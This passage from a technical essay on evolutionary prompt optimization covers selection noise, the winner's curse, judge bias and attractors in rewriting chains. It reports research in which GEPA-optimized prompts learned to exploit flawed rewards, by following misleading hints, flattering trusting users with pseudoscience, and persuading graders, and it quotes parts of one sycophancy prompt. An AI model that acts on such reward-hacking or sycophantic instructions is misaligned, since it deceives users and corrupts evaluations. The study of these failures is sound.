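or 5.5 points. The real difference is only 2 points, so the better prompt loses about 36% of the time, with ties split evenly. The table gives the same calculation for other prompts that face an 80% rival.

| True accuracy of the better prompt | Chance it loses, 100 questions each | Chance it loses, 400 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 43% | 36% |
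| 82% | 36% | 24% |
| 85% | 18% | 3% |
| 90% | 2% | under 0.01% |

For the 82% prompt to lose only 5% of the time, each prompt would have to be tested on about 2,100 questions, 21 times what Promptbreeder uses. Testing both prompts on the same questions reduces the number needed, because only questions where their results differ add noise. If they differ on 10% of questions, the better prompt loses about 26% of the time on a batch of 100.

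A 2-point advantage can still add up over many tournaments, but only if rewriting preserves the wording that produces it. Promptbreeder's runs are short, so that wording has little time to spread.

Real searches show the same weakness. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied at 16 correct answers out of 24 during development, then differed by 8.3 points on 120 new examples. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compares prompts' search scores with their scores on new questions. Across 34 model-benchmark combinations, the median correlation was only 0.20, and the chosen prompt typically beat the average candidate by 1.7 points. The comparison mostly covered top-scoring candidates, which lowers the correlation, but a search makes its final choice among those candidates.

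### Why the best score is too high

Noise also tends to inflate the winning prompt's score. A prompt can come first because it is good or because it happened to be tested on easy questions, and the highest score in a large group usually reflects some of both. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse.

Promptbreeder's math runs involved 1,000 to 2,000 evaluations. If every prompt in a run had a true accuracy of 80%, the best of 1,000 evaluations would still score about 92%. This selection bias doesn't inflate the 83.9%, which comes from separate test questions, but which unit reached the test depended partly on luck.

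Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding to calculate the size of the effect. Suppose the true accuracies of K candidates have a standard deviation of s, and each measurement has a standard error of e. On average, the candidate with the best measured score appears to exceed the group's mean by

κ × √(s² + e²)

where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.25 for 50 candidates. Only a fraction of that lead is real:

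s²/(s² + e²)

With 50 candidates and a standard error of 4 points, the winner's real lead depends heavily on how much the candidates differ. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner appears to lead the average by 10 points but really leads by 2. If the standard deviation is 10 points, it appears to lead by 24 and really leads by 21. Tournaments scored on 100 questions therefore work well early in a run, when some prompts are sensible and others are useless, but the winners are mostly determined by luck once most of the prompts are decent.

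Hu and Tang then measured the gap in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. With 16 selection questions, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, so the loops mostly chose among changes that were harmful or made little difference.

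They found the same problem in GEPA's validation scores. The table gives average gains with 16 validation questions, in percentage points.

| Task | Gain on the validation questions | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (sorting bank customers' questions) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

About half of the apparent improvement was real on TREC, where there was much to gain, but almost none was real on the other two tasks. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best programs, the reported gain was 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gain was 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

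Using 256 validation questions made the reported gains much more accurate, but GEPA's prompts were no better on new questions. Larger evaluations used up the budget, so GEPA tried far fewer prompts. A noisy score can therefore be good enough to find an improvement even if it measures the size of that improvement poorly.

### How often optimization helps

Other recent measurements also show that part of the gain disappears on new questions. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, examined 17 optimization runs that returned an edited prompt. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 points on test questions. Twelve runs improved on validation, but three of those got worse on the test. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an optimized prompt raised the score on 500 new tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than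 on the 24 validation tasks.

Optimizing a prompt sometimes lowers its score. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six methods on four tasks with Claude Haiku, three times each. Of the 72 runs, 49% ended below the score of the model with no optimized prompt, though on one task all six methods helped, by up to 6.8 points. *MAGE* (2026) reports a larger drop. GEPA, given 30 training examples, produced prompts that scored 34.0%, while the prompt it started from scored 62.4%. The test had only 50 questions, but the small sample can't explain a 28-point gap.

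The gap doesn't always appear. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) describes a loop that refined prompts on 150 clinical notes, and the prompts did about as well on 150 new notes. A gap also doesn't mean that the prompts have memorized their training questions. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) tested an optimizer that rewrites a prompt in response to written criticism. After ten passes through 30 examples, training accuracy was about the same as after one pass, with no sign of memorization.

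The same optimizer also failed to learn from examples with consistently wrong labels. A prompt that described the wrong labeling would presumably have scored far better, but the optimizer didn't find one. Even a large score advantage can't guide a search unless the rewriting model produces a prompt that has it.

### What the score leaves undecided

A new prompt can change many answers even when accuracy barely changes. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's runs, on a task about courtroom hearsay, the optimized prompt got one fewer test question right than the original, but 17 of the 49 answers switched between right and wrong. Accuracy therefore gives a search little basis for choosing between the two behaviors.

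Promptbreeder's results include a clear case of wording that selection by score did not correct. For CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, Fernando and colleagues list a problem description that begins "Solve the multiple choice math word problem", although the questions aren't about math. The winning unit kept that phrase in both of its task prompts and scored 85.4%, against 73.3% for PS+. The false description apparently caused too few wrong answers for tournaments of 100 questions to remove it. On ETHOS, by contrast, a description that didn't name the task left room for many more right answers, and the loop gained most of them.

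## What does the loop do when the score rewards the wrong thing?

On GSM8K or ETHOS, a prompt that does the task better also scores higher, so those results don't show whether the loop optimizes the score or performance on the task. Testing this requires a flawed score that a prompt can raise by doing the task worse. A loop that optimizes the score should find such prompts. If the mutator's bias toward instructions that look good determines the output instead, the loop should keep producing sensible prompts that score badly.

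In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll gave the GEPA optimizer three deliberately flawed reward functions.

### How GEPA searches

In each round, GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) picks one prompt from a pool, has a model answer a small batch of examples with it, and records the responses and their scores. A second model, the optimizer, reads this record, analyzes what went wrong and writes a revised prompt. If the revision scores higher than the original on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a larger validation set. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for software work, adds that the record can include tool calls and intermediate steps, and that crossover can combine lessons from different prompts.

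GEPA chooses parents from a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt matches or beats on every example. Suppose prompt A gets validation questions 1, 2 and 3 right, prompt B gets only question 4 right, and prompt C gets questions 1 and 2 right. A solves everything C solves as well as question 3, so C drops out. B stays despite having the lowest total, because no other prompt solves question 4. GEPA picks parents in proportion to the number of questions they are best on, so it picks A three times as often as B. In a Promptbreeder tournament on all four questions, B would lose to C.

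A frontier like this can also preserve a prompt that exploits a flaw in the score. If the exploit works on only one kind of question, the prompt still scores highest on those questions, so it remains available for rewriting even if its total score is low. Unlike Promptbreeder's mutator, GEPA's optimizer also receives information about which responses earned a reward, and can infer the flaw from them.

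### Three rewards with a built-in flaw

| Setting | The model's task | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint that points to a wrong answer | The hinted answer if there is a hint, otherwise the correct one |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users who have false or speculative ideas | Agreeing with users who have followed AI advice uncritically, but not with skeptical ones |
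| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases, as in ROCK → ROLL → DICE, then criticize the links | Links that a grading model accepts after reading the criticism |

In Hinted MMLU, a model that answered every question correctly would earn only half of the possible reward. A model that followed every hint and answered the other questions correctly would earn all of it, even though half of its answers would be wrong. In Word Chain, honest criticism gives the grader reasons to reject a link, so a model can score higher by insisting that the work is sound.

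Biddulph and Carroll also trained models on the same rewards by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded responses more likely. This produces no optimized prompt to read, so they looked for the exploit in the reasoning the model writes before answering. For GEPA, they checked whether the optimized prompt described the exploit.

GEPA found prompts that caused hacking in all three settings. Most of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit in plain words, while models trained by reinforcement learning that hacked about as often mentioned the exploit less consistently.

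One prompt from the sycophancy setting explicitly tells the model to scan its memories of the user for signs of trust or skepticism. If the user consults professionals or checks facts, the model should treat the user's suspicion as a delusion or a stress reaction, but if the user acts on advice without review, it should treat the same suspicion as "objectively true and supported by hidden knowledge or advanced tech". The models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned that they treated users differently based on how trusting they were.

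So the score easily outweighed any tendency the optimizer had to avoid writing such instructions. But selection wasn't the only cause. The optimizer had access to the rewards and could write the exploit into a prompt as soon as it detected the pattern, which counts as transmission in the Price equation. In Promptbreeder, the mutator would have to produce the exploit by chance or get it through the Lamarckian operator. If the answer key counted hinted answers as correct, that operator would collect solutions that followed hints and prompt the mutator to infer the instruction that had produced them.

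The plain wording also comes from the optimizer, since nothing in the reward favors readable prompts. Biddulph and Carroll point out that gradient-based prompt search can steer a model with strings that look random, but they don't expect a language model to write such strings unless someone trains it to. In these experiments, the reward largely determined what the prompts told the model to do, and the optimizer's usual style kept them readable.

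The full sycophancy prompt also required heavy bolding, no section headers and a set order of paragraphs, none of which served either purpose. An automatic method for stripping out whatever did not contribute to the reward removed these rules and kept the procedure for sorting users.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is somewhat lopsided. Biddulph and Carroll chose settings in which a model can hack without reasoning about it first, so they expected its reasoning to reveal little. In prompt evolution, the answering model's weights never change, so the prompt has to contain everything learned during the search.

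### Deleting the exploit

The researchers then had a language model delete the descriptions of hacking from the optimized prompts and leave the rest. In general, the flawed reward fell, hacking became less frequent, and performance on the intended task rose. The deleted sentences had therefore been raising the score while hurting task performance, which other parts of the same prompts had improved.

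In a few cases, the model deleted the main description of the exploit but left text that still induced it, though less often. In the hint setting, one leftover sentence was "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". It made the model copy the hint's answer more often when the hint was a fake script that seemed to grade the answer. In the sycophancy setting, advice to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of hacking could also induce hacking, even without an explanation.

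The loop selects prompts by the behavior they cause, and these sentences cause hacking without recommending it. A reader who checks an evolved prompt only for explicit instructions to cheat will miss them. Biddulph and Carroll think a person could still spot such oddities in a single prompt, which seems reasonable for prompts as short as theirs.

An exploit that the model already uses may not appear in the prompt, because selection has no variation to act on if every prompt leads to the same behavior. In an early version of Word Chain, the task asked the model to assess its links "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but it often wrote no criticism even before optimization, so the optimized prompt didn't have to mention the trick. Biddulph and Carroll fixed this by telling the model to list as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid.

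In two of the three settings, no prompt optimized by GEPA earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. The gap narrowed when the optimizer was given responses from a model already trained on the flawed reward, even without that model's reasoning. GEPA therefore fell short at least partly because it didn't find the better exploits. Some strategies may also be hard to put into words.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports similar results from a larger comparison, in which several methods searched systems of rules for loopholes. Some systems were realistic regulations, based on historical cases, whose loopholes interact. Others were synthetic or fictional rules with planted loopholes. The table gives the percentage of loopholes that each method found. EvoPrompt is the evolutionary optimizer with fixed rewriting instructions, and best-of-N generates many attempts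 and keeps the best.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Evolving prompts with EvoPrompt found about as many planted loopholes as reinforcement learning in the synthetic rules and more in the fictional ones. It found fewer in the historical rules, where methods must keep adapting as earlier loopholes close. EvoPrompt clearly beat best-of-N only on the synthetic rules, so on the other two sets, filtering the model's first ideas by score found most of what evolution found.

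### Prompt hacking without a planted flaw

Ordinary scores can also reward the wrong thing. Singhal and colleagues call it "prompt hacking" when a prompt games the evaluation criteria instead of satisfying them as intended. Such a prompt typically adds limits that are not in the task, because a narrower range of responses is more likely to pass. If the task asks for fewer than 300 words, for example, the rewritten prompt may set the limit at 200. TextGrad, an optimizer that revises a prompt in response to a model's written criticism, changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". Other prompts banned words that the task allowed.

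To measure this, the researchers started from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. They kept the 148 prompts on which GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 attempts, a subset they called IFEval-Hard. TextGrad and the researchers' own optimizer, PrefPO, then rewrote each prompt separately for 15 rounds. Both optimizers used GPT-5 to rewrite the prompts and GPT-4o to write the responses. The final version of each prompt was the first to pass all 20 of its test runs, or the one with the highest pass rate if none did.

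This rule heavily penalizes occasional failures. A prompt that works 95% of the time passes 20 runs in a row only 36% of the time, while one that works 99.5% of the time passes 90% of the time. A needlessly strict word limit is an easy way to gain those last few percentage points, and the program that checks the word count can't detect any loss of quality.

GPT-4.1 judged whether each prompt added restrictions beyond the criteria, with a majority vote over three runs.

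| Prompts | Judged to be hacks | Passed all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | none, by design |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO told to make minimal changes | 31% | 75.7% |

TextGrad and PrefPO passed about equally often, but TextGrad produced more than twice as many suspected hacks. The tasks, criteria and rewriting model were the same, so the score alone does not determine how much gaming occurs. Singhal and colleagues suggest that comparing two outputs may lead to more cautious edits than criticizing one, and that restrictions have fewer chances to pile up because PrefPO rewrites only the losing prompt. They did not test either explanation separately.

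The absolute rates are uncertain because one language model did all the judging. Its three votes were unanimous for 83% to 91% of the optimized prompts, but a model can make the same mistake three times. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimized prompts. In one, a request for business ideas for developing regions, it treated the instruction to respond in English as an unnecessary restriction. If the judge flagged 12.8% of all harmless prompts and caught every real hack, the true rates would be about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO.

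That correction may be too small for TextGrad. The judge is instructed to go through every line, and TextGrad's prompts were about three times as long as PrefPO's, so the judge had more lines to object to. Having people check a sample would show how much of the gap is real.

### When a language model supplies the score

Promptbreeder's reported runs used an answer key, but many tasks have none, so designers often have a language model do the grading. Word Chain showed that prompts can evolve to persuade such a grader to score them higher. The grader's own prior causes a subtler problem, even without any such persuasion.

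Suppose that a judge reads each prompt and gives extra credit for text that a language model would be likely to write:

score(x) = quality(x) + λ · log prior(x)

Here λ (the Greek letter lambda) measures the strength of the judge's taste for familiar text. If the judge and the mutator have the same prior, putting this score into the earlier formula for the long-run balance gives

frequency of x ∝ prior(x)^(1 + νλ) × exp(ν · quality(x))

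The prior now counts twice, once because the mutator writes familiar text more often and once because the judge rewards it. For a less familiar text to overtake a familiar one that the mutator writes r times as often, its advantage in quality has to exceed

(1/ν + λ) × log r

With an answer key, λ is zero, and stronger selection can make the prior's influence arbitrarily small. In the earlier example, the mutator writes one form four times as often as its rival. If λ is 0.05, the judge gives the more common form about 7 extra percentage points. This raises the advantage the rival needs from 7 points to 14 at ν = 20, and from a tenth of a point to 7 points at ν = 1,400. More questions per tournament or a larger population won't remove those 7 points, because they are part of the score the loop selects on.

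In practice, judges usually read the answers a prompt produces. PrefPO hides the prompts from the judge by design. The bias then favors prompts that produce familiar answers, even if the prompts themselves are unfamiliar. The formula no longer holds exactly, but the judge's prior is still part of the score.

PrefPO's runs without correct answers show where a judge's standard can fall short. Accuracy dropped substantially on three of the nine reasoning tasks: from 85.9% to 77.4% on movie recommendations, from 91.5% to 80.7% on identifying shapes, and from 81.8% to 67.7% on working out whom a pronoun refers to. On the pronoun task, Singhal and colleagues also varied the number of training examples from 5 to 50. More examples improved accuracy when correct answers were provided. Without them, accuracy stayed flat, probably because the judge could not reliably tell which outputs were better.

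### How strongly do judges favor familiar text?

Researchers have mostly studied this as self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly. One proposed cause is familiarity. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text that a model predicts well, no matter who wrote it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites this result as a reason to treat self-preference as a special case of a general preference for familiar text.

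Self-preference still appears in recent measurements with careful controls. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every judge favored its own answers, even when they were among the weakest. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. It measures how much more a judge favors a related model than human raters do, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. The result was positive for most pairs of judge and related model.

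*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives the strongest reason for doubt. A judge that can't solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer because it is guessing. To test this, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checked whether the judge chose it as often. In reproductions of four well-known studies, this guessing accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the reported values lost statistical significance.

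The two explanations have different effects on a prompt-evolution loop. Guessing adds noise to the score, which lowers ν but doesn't pull the population toward the judge's own style. A real preference adds to λ. The medical result leaves open another possibility, that a model may make an error in its answer and then, as the judge, mark the answer correct because of the same error. This also brings the model's tendencies into the score, even though it isn't a preference.

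Familiarity explains only part of what judges prefer. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compares answers in different languages, found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity, or 9% to 16% of the variation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares outputs within the quarter that each judge found least surprising. On a ratio where 1 means no self-preference, judges still scored 1.48 on coding problems, but only 1.03 on health questions. The single term λ · log prior(x) is therefore a simplification, and its size probably depends heavily on the task.

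Using a different model as the judge may not remove the bias either. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* analyzes data in which several models choose among texts by several writers. The models shared a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If the judge and the mutator come from different companies but favor the same kind of prose, the prior still affects the score.

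Swapping the mutator is harder to interpret as a test when the same model also judges, because replacing it changes both the prior and the score. The experimenter has to swap the two roles separately. Singhal and colleagues did this on IFEval-Hard, starting with GPT-4o in both roles. Upgrading the rewriting model to GPT-5 improved performance by 11.5%, while upgrading the judge improved it by 6.1%. A program checked the final responses. If another language model had checked them, biases it shared with the models in the loop could have made prompts look better without improving them, and only human ratings or an answer key would reveal the difference.

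## Where does a language model push text when nothing selects?

A rewriting model's own tendencies are easiest to see when no answer key or judge chooses among its texts. In a neutral chain, a model rewrites a text repeatedly, and the experimenter keeps every valid version. If the text moves steadily in one direction, or keeps returning to the same few forms, selection can't be the cause.

### Iterated learning

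Researchers who study the origins of language analyzed chains of this kind long before language models could write well. People learn a language from others who also learned it, so learners' biases can build up over generations. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if every learner reasons by Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with the same prior, which assigns a probability to every possible language. The learner hears some utterances from the previous learner, uses them to update the prior into a posterior, and picks a language at random in proportion to its posterior probability.

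Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as a chain of such learners grows, the probability that the newest learner speaks a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever language the first learner spoke.

Suppose learners choose between two writing styles, A and B, with prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Each learner sees one sample from the previous learner, and the sample shows the true style with probability 0.9. After a sample that looks like A, the probability of A is

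0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.973

and after a sample that looks like B, it is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.308

If the current learner holds A, the next one holds A with probability 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308, or about 0.906. If the current learner holds B, the probability is 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308, or about 0.374. In the long run, switches from A to B must be as common as switches from B to A:

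share of A × (1 − 0.906) = (1 − share of A) × 0.374

The share of A that satisfies this is 0.8, the prior.

The starting style fades because it reaches later learners only through a series of noisy samples, while the prior influences every learner directly. The prior is also the only distribution of styles that the process leaves unchanged. If one learner's style is drawn from the prior, and the next learner draws a style according to its probability given the first learner's sample, then the new style and the sample have the same joint distribution as the old style and the sample. The new style therefore follows the prior too.

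Clearer samples slow the chain without changing where it ends. The table shows the chance that a learner holds A when the chain began with B.

| Learners since the start | Sample shows the true style 90% of the time | Sample shows the true style 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 5% |
| 5 | 77% | 21% |
| 10 | 80% | 37% |
| 50 | 80% | 76% |

If learners always pick the most probable style instead of sampling one, the endpoint depends on how much information passes between them as well as on the prior, as Griffiths and Kalish found. In the example, such a learner copies the style of the sample, because even a B-like sample outweighs the prior, so the long-run share of A is 50%. If samples show the true style only 70% of the time, the prior outweighs any single sample, every learner picks A, and the share is 100%.

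Experiments with chains of people fit the sampling theory fairly well. In *Iterated Learning* (Kalish et al., 2007), each participant learned a mathematical function from the previous participant's answers, and the chains drifted toward the learners' own biases, as the theory predicted.

The theory applies less clearly to language models, which may not update a prior by Bayes' rule. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) avoid assuming that models have priors in the way people do. But we can calculate the long-run share of texts with a feature without assuming Bayesian reasoning. If a mutator adds the feature to a fraction a of the texts that lack it and removes it from a fraction b of the texts that have it, that share is a/(a + b).

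A slight bias can therefore have a large effect, even if someone who inspected a single rewrite would probably not notice it. A mutator that adds a polite phrase to 5% of plain prompts, and removes it from 1% of polite ones, will eventually make 83% of prompts polite. If all the prompts start out plain, 44% will be polite after 12 rewrites, about the number a typical Promptbreeder prompt goes through in a run.

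### Three hundred rewrites of a small program

Gurkan and colleagues ran neutral chains on programs that steer an agent around a grid. At each step, a model received the current program, a list of permitted commands and an instruction to modify the program. The software checked only whether the result was a valid program, and returned invalid ones to the model for correction.

The researchers counted distinct programs and distinct structures. A program's structure is its arrangement of branches and loops, regardless of which action, direction or test fills each slot. For example, replacing "turn left" with "turn right" makes a new program but not a new structure.

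To test the effect of wording, they had ChatGPT write 50 versions of the instruction "Produce a mutated program". They ran each version from three starting programs with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which gave 150 chains of 300 rewrites each. In 71% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 100 distinct programs. In 87%, it produced fewer than 20 distinct structures, so over 93% of the rewrites in those chains repeated an earlier structure.

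The median chain visited about 10 structures. A classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code, visited about 143 over the same number of steps. The programming language therefore allowed far more variety than the model produced.

Gurkan and colleagues then repeated four of the wordings 30 times each from the same starting program. The averages were very consistent across repeats.

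| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

With the word "exploratory", the model matched the classical operator. But the effect of wording was hard to predict. From the smallest starting program, asking for a program "with structural changes" led to 124 distinct programs, while asking for "a change to the existing structure" led to 28.

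Five instructions that asked for slight, minor or small changes each led to only 4 distinct programs when the model started from the smallest program, but to between 155 and 241 when it started from the largest. Gurkan and colleagues call the effect of starting size modest, which seems like an understatement for these five instructions. The largest program still passed through only 4 to 7 structures. It led to more distinct programs because it had more slots in which the model could swap one word for another.

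These counts have two possible explanations. The model may pull programs toward forms it tends to produce, or it may change them so little that they stay near the start. The second explanation must hold for some chains. The highest program count in the study is 301 after 300 rewrites, so the counts include the starting program. A chain with only one structure therefore kept the one it started with. In iterated learning terms, the starting program still strongly influences that chain, so the chain gives little information about the model's prior.

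The order in which the chains visited programs is more informative. Many chains settled into alternating between two programs. Others stayed among a few similar programs for dozens of rewrites, then jumped to a different group and got stuck there. The researchers call these groups attractors, a term from dynamical systems for states that a process tends to reach and then stay in.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the wording of the instructions. Gurkan and colleagues tried the same four instructions on seven models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. In one chain, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 6 programs, all with the same structure. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures, more than the classical operator's average. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini explored more with reasoning on. Each combination of model and instruction had only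 one chain, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

These results are for programs in a tiny artificial language, and prompts can vary in many more ways. English instructions are also far more common in a model's training data than such programs, so the model's biases about English instructions may be stronger. The figure of 10 structures in 300 rewrites therefore doesn't carry over to prompts.

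### What happens to prose

Experiments on prose can show more directly whether later texts in a chain still depend on the starting text. Perez and colleagues started chains from 20 human-written texts that varied widely in length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language). Six models each rewrote the texts 50 times under one of three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers ran every chain five times.

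To see how much of the starting text survived, they fitted a straight line to each property:

final value = I + s × initial value

A slope s of 1 would mean that differences between the starting texts survived in full, and a slope of 0 would mean that they disappeared. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. Its position is the value at which a text would stop changing on average, which is I/(1 − s), where I is the intercept. If s were 0.25 and I were 300 characters, the position would be 400 characters. A text of 1,000 characters would shrink on average to 550 after one chain of 50 rewrites, and to about 438 after a second chain that started from the result.

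Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. This is a weak finding by itself, because any slope between −1 and 1 counts as an attractor. The differences in strength are more useful. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and it fell quickly to almost zero. A mutator with this tendency might remove the insults from a hate-speech detection prompt that quotes them as examples, unless removing them lowered the prompt's score.

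Length had weaker attractors. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral-8x7B tended to lengthen them. Using a different model as the mutator in a prompt-evolution loop could therefore change prompt length even if the score didn't depend on it.

Looser instructions pulled texts more strongly toward the attractor. The pull was strongest for "continue", followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". Promptbreeder's seed mutation prompts cover a similar range. One begins "Say that instruction again in another way", while another includes the phrase "let it inspire you to do something related". If the pattern holds for prompts, the looser mutation prompt would replace more of the parent's content with whatever the model tends to write. Promptbreeder's zero-order operator is the extreme case because it ignores the parent altogether.

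A model's first rewrite can also be misleading about where a chain will go. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

### Why paraphrases alternate

The two-program cycles have a close parallel in ordinary prose. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. Each version resembled the one from two steps earlier, even though many other paraphrases were possible. In one chain from GPT-4o mini, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", then "acts as a protection" in the next version, then "serves as a safeguard" again.

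Wang and colleagues measured this by taking the average edit distance, scaled from 0 to 1, between each version and the version two steps before, and subtracting it from 1. On English sentences, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A text that had stopped changing would also score close to 1, but comparisons of all 15 versions showed two groups, the odd-numbered versions and the even-numbered versions.

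The instruction probably contributes to the alternation. A paraphrase has to differ from the current text, and the previous version meets that requirement, has the same meaning and uses wording that the model is likely to produce. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and required a text different from both, the cycle grew to three steps.

The pattern also held for tasks closer to rewriting an instruction. Wang and colleagues asked models to polish or clarify paragraphs, much as a mutation prompt might ask for a clearer version of a task prompt. The two-step score was 0.86 for polishing and 0.83 for clarification, compared with 0.80 for paraphrasing. The texts were still paragraphs of general prose, and a task prompt is usually much shorter.

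Switching at random among four paraphrasing instructions did not remove the cycle, and neither did switching among four models. The other models' texts also became steadily easier for Llama3-8B to predict as the chains went on. The models therefore seem to share some preferences, as in the data on judges. If two mutators pull prompts toward the same wording, swapping one for the other won't reveal that pull.

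But these chains involved some selection. At each step, the model generated ten candidates and the researchers kept the one to which it assigned the highest probability. This favors familiar text, as a judge biased toward such text would. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycles, so part of their strength came from the selection rule. Promptbreeder's mutator has no such rule, so its prompts should alternate less.

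### Pictures that end in a few motifs

*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) reports an experiment in which Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a description, the model LLaVA described the picture, and that description became the next prompt. The researchers chose 100 varied starting descriptions and ran each at seven temperatures, which gave 700 chains of 100 steps.

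One chain began with a prime minister studying papers about a fragile peace deal. Its pictures shifted to people reading in a library, then to the library's architecture, and finally to a luxurious room decorated in red. Across all the chains, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including lighthouses at sea, gothic cathedrals, palace interiors and city streets at night.

The number 12 comes from a clustering method that divides any collection into groups and looks for the point where adding more groups helps little. The method would also find groups among the starting descriptions, and some of the 12 are broad, such as "domestic scenes and food imagery". Chains with unrelated starts and different temperatures ended in the same groups, which is better evidence for convergence.

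In a test of four image-describing models and four image generators, the choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how far the content moved per step, and the choice of image generator explained 0.2%. This suggests that much of the drift comes from the describing model, though the test measured how fast the chains moved, not where they ended.

In longer runs of up to 1,000 rounds, a stable motif sometimes gave way to another generic one after several hundred rounds, according to Scimex's report *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*. Gurkan and colleagues saw similar jumps between groups of programs. A chain that looks settled may therefore still move to another common pattern, which a short experiment can miss.

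### Derailment and escape

Fernando and colleagues, who designed Promptbreeder, warn that unconstrained self-prompting "can diverge (derailment) or get stuck in an attractor". They observed both failures when they fed a model's output back to it with no other context, though they give no figures. Gurkan and colleagues cite similar work by Nicolas Tacheny, who found that such loops may settle or keep wandering, depending on the prompt.

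Fernando and colleagues also found that higher temperatures helped the model escape from attractors. This seems to conflict with the other experiments. Hintze and colleagues found the same general motifs at every temperature, and Wang and colleagues still saw two-step cycles at higher temperatures, until the text turned into nonsense. In the chains that Perez and colleagues ran with Llama3-8B, a higher temperature strengthened attraction when the instruction was to rephrase or take inspiration.

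The two-style example suggests how these results could fit together. Noisier samples make it easier for the chain to leave any particular style, but they also make it lose the influence of its starting style and approach the prior faster. A higher temperature could likewise keep a prompt from getting stuck in one wording while moving it faster toward what the model generally writes. The analogy is imperfect because temperature also affects which texts the model is likely to produce, and a high enough temperature leads to derailment.

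Promptbreeder's mutator starts at a temperature between 1.0 and 2.0, whereas the neutral chains run by Gurkan and colleagues used 1.0 and those run by Wang and colleagues normally used 0.6. The mutator also has no instruction tuning, unlike most of the models in the other experiments. When Perez and colleagues compared tuned and untuned versions of two models, tuning strengthened the attraction toward low toxicity but weakened that toward a particular level of difficulty. Promptbreeder may therefore be more prone to derailment, and less prone to repetition, than these chains suggest.

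### From a neutral chain to a loop with a score

A neutral chain is most informative about traits that the score ignores, because it provides a baseline for the scored run. Both runs have to use the same mutator, mutation prompts and number of rewrites, since each can change the result.

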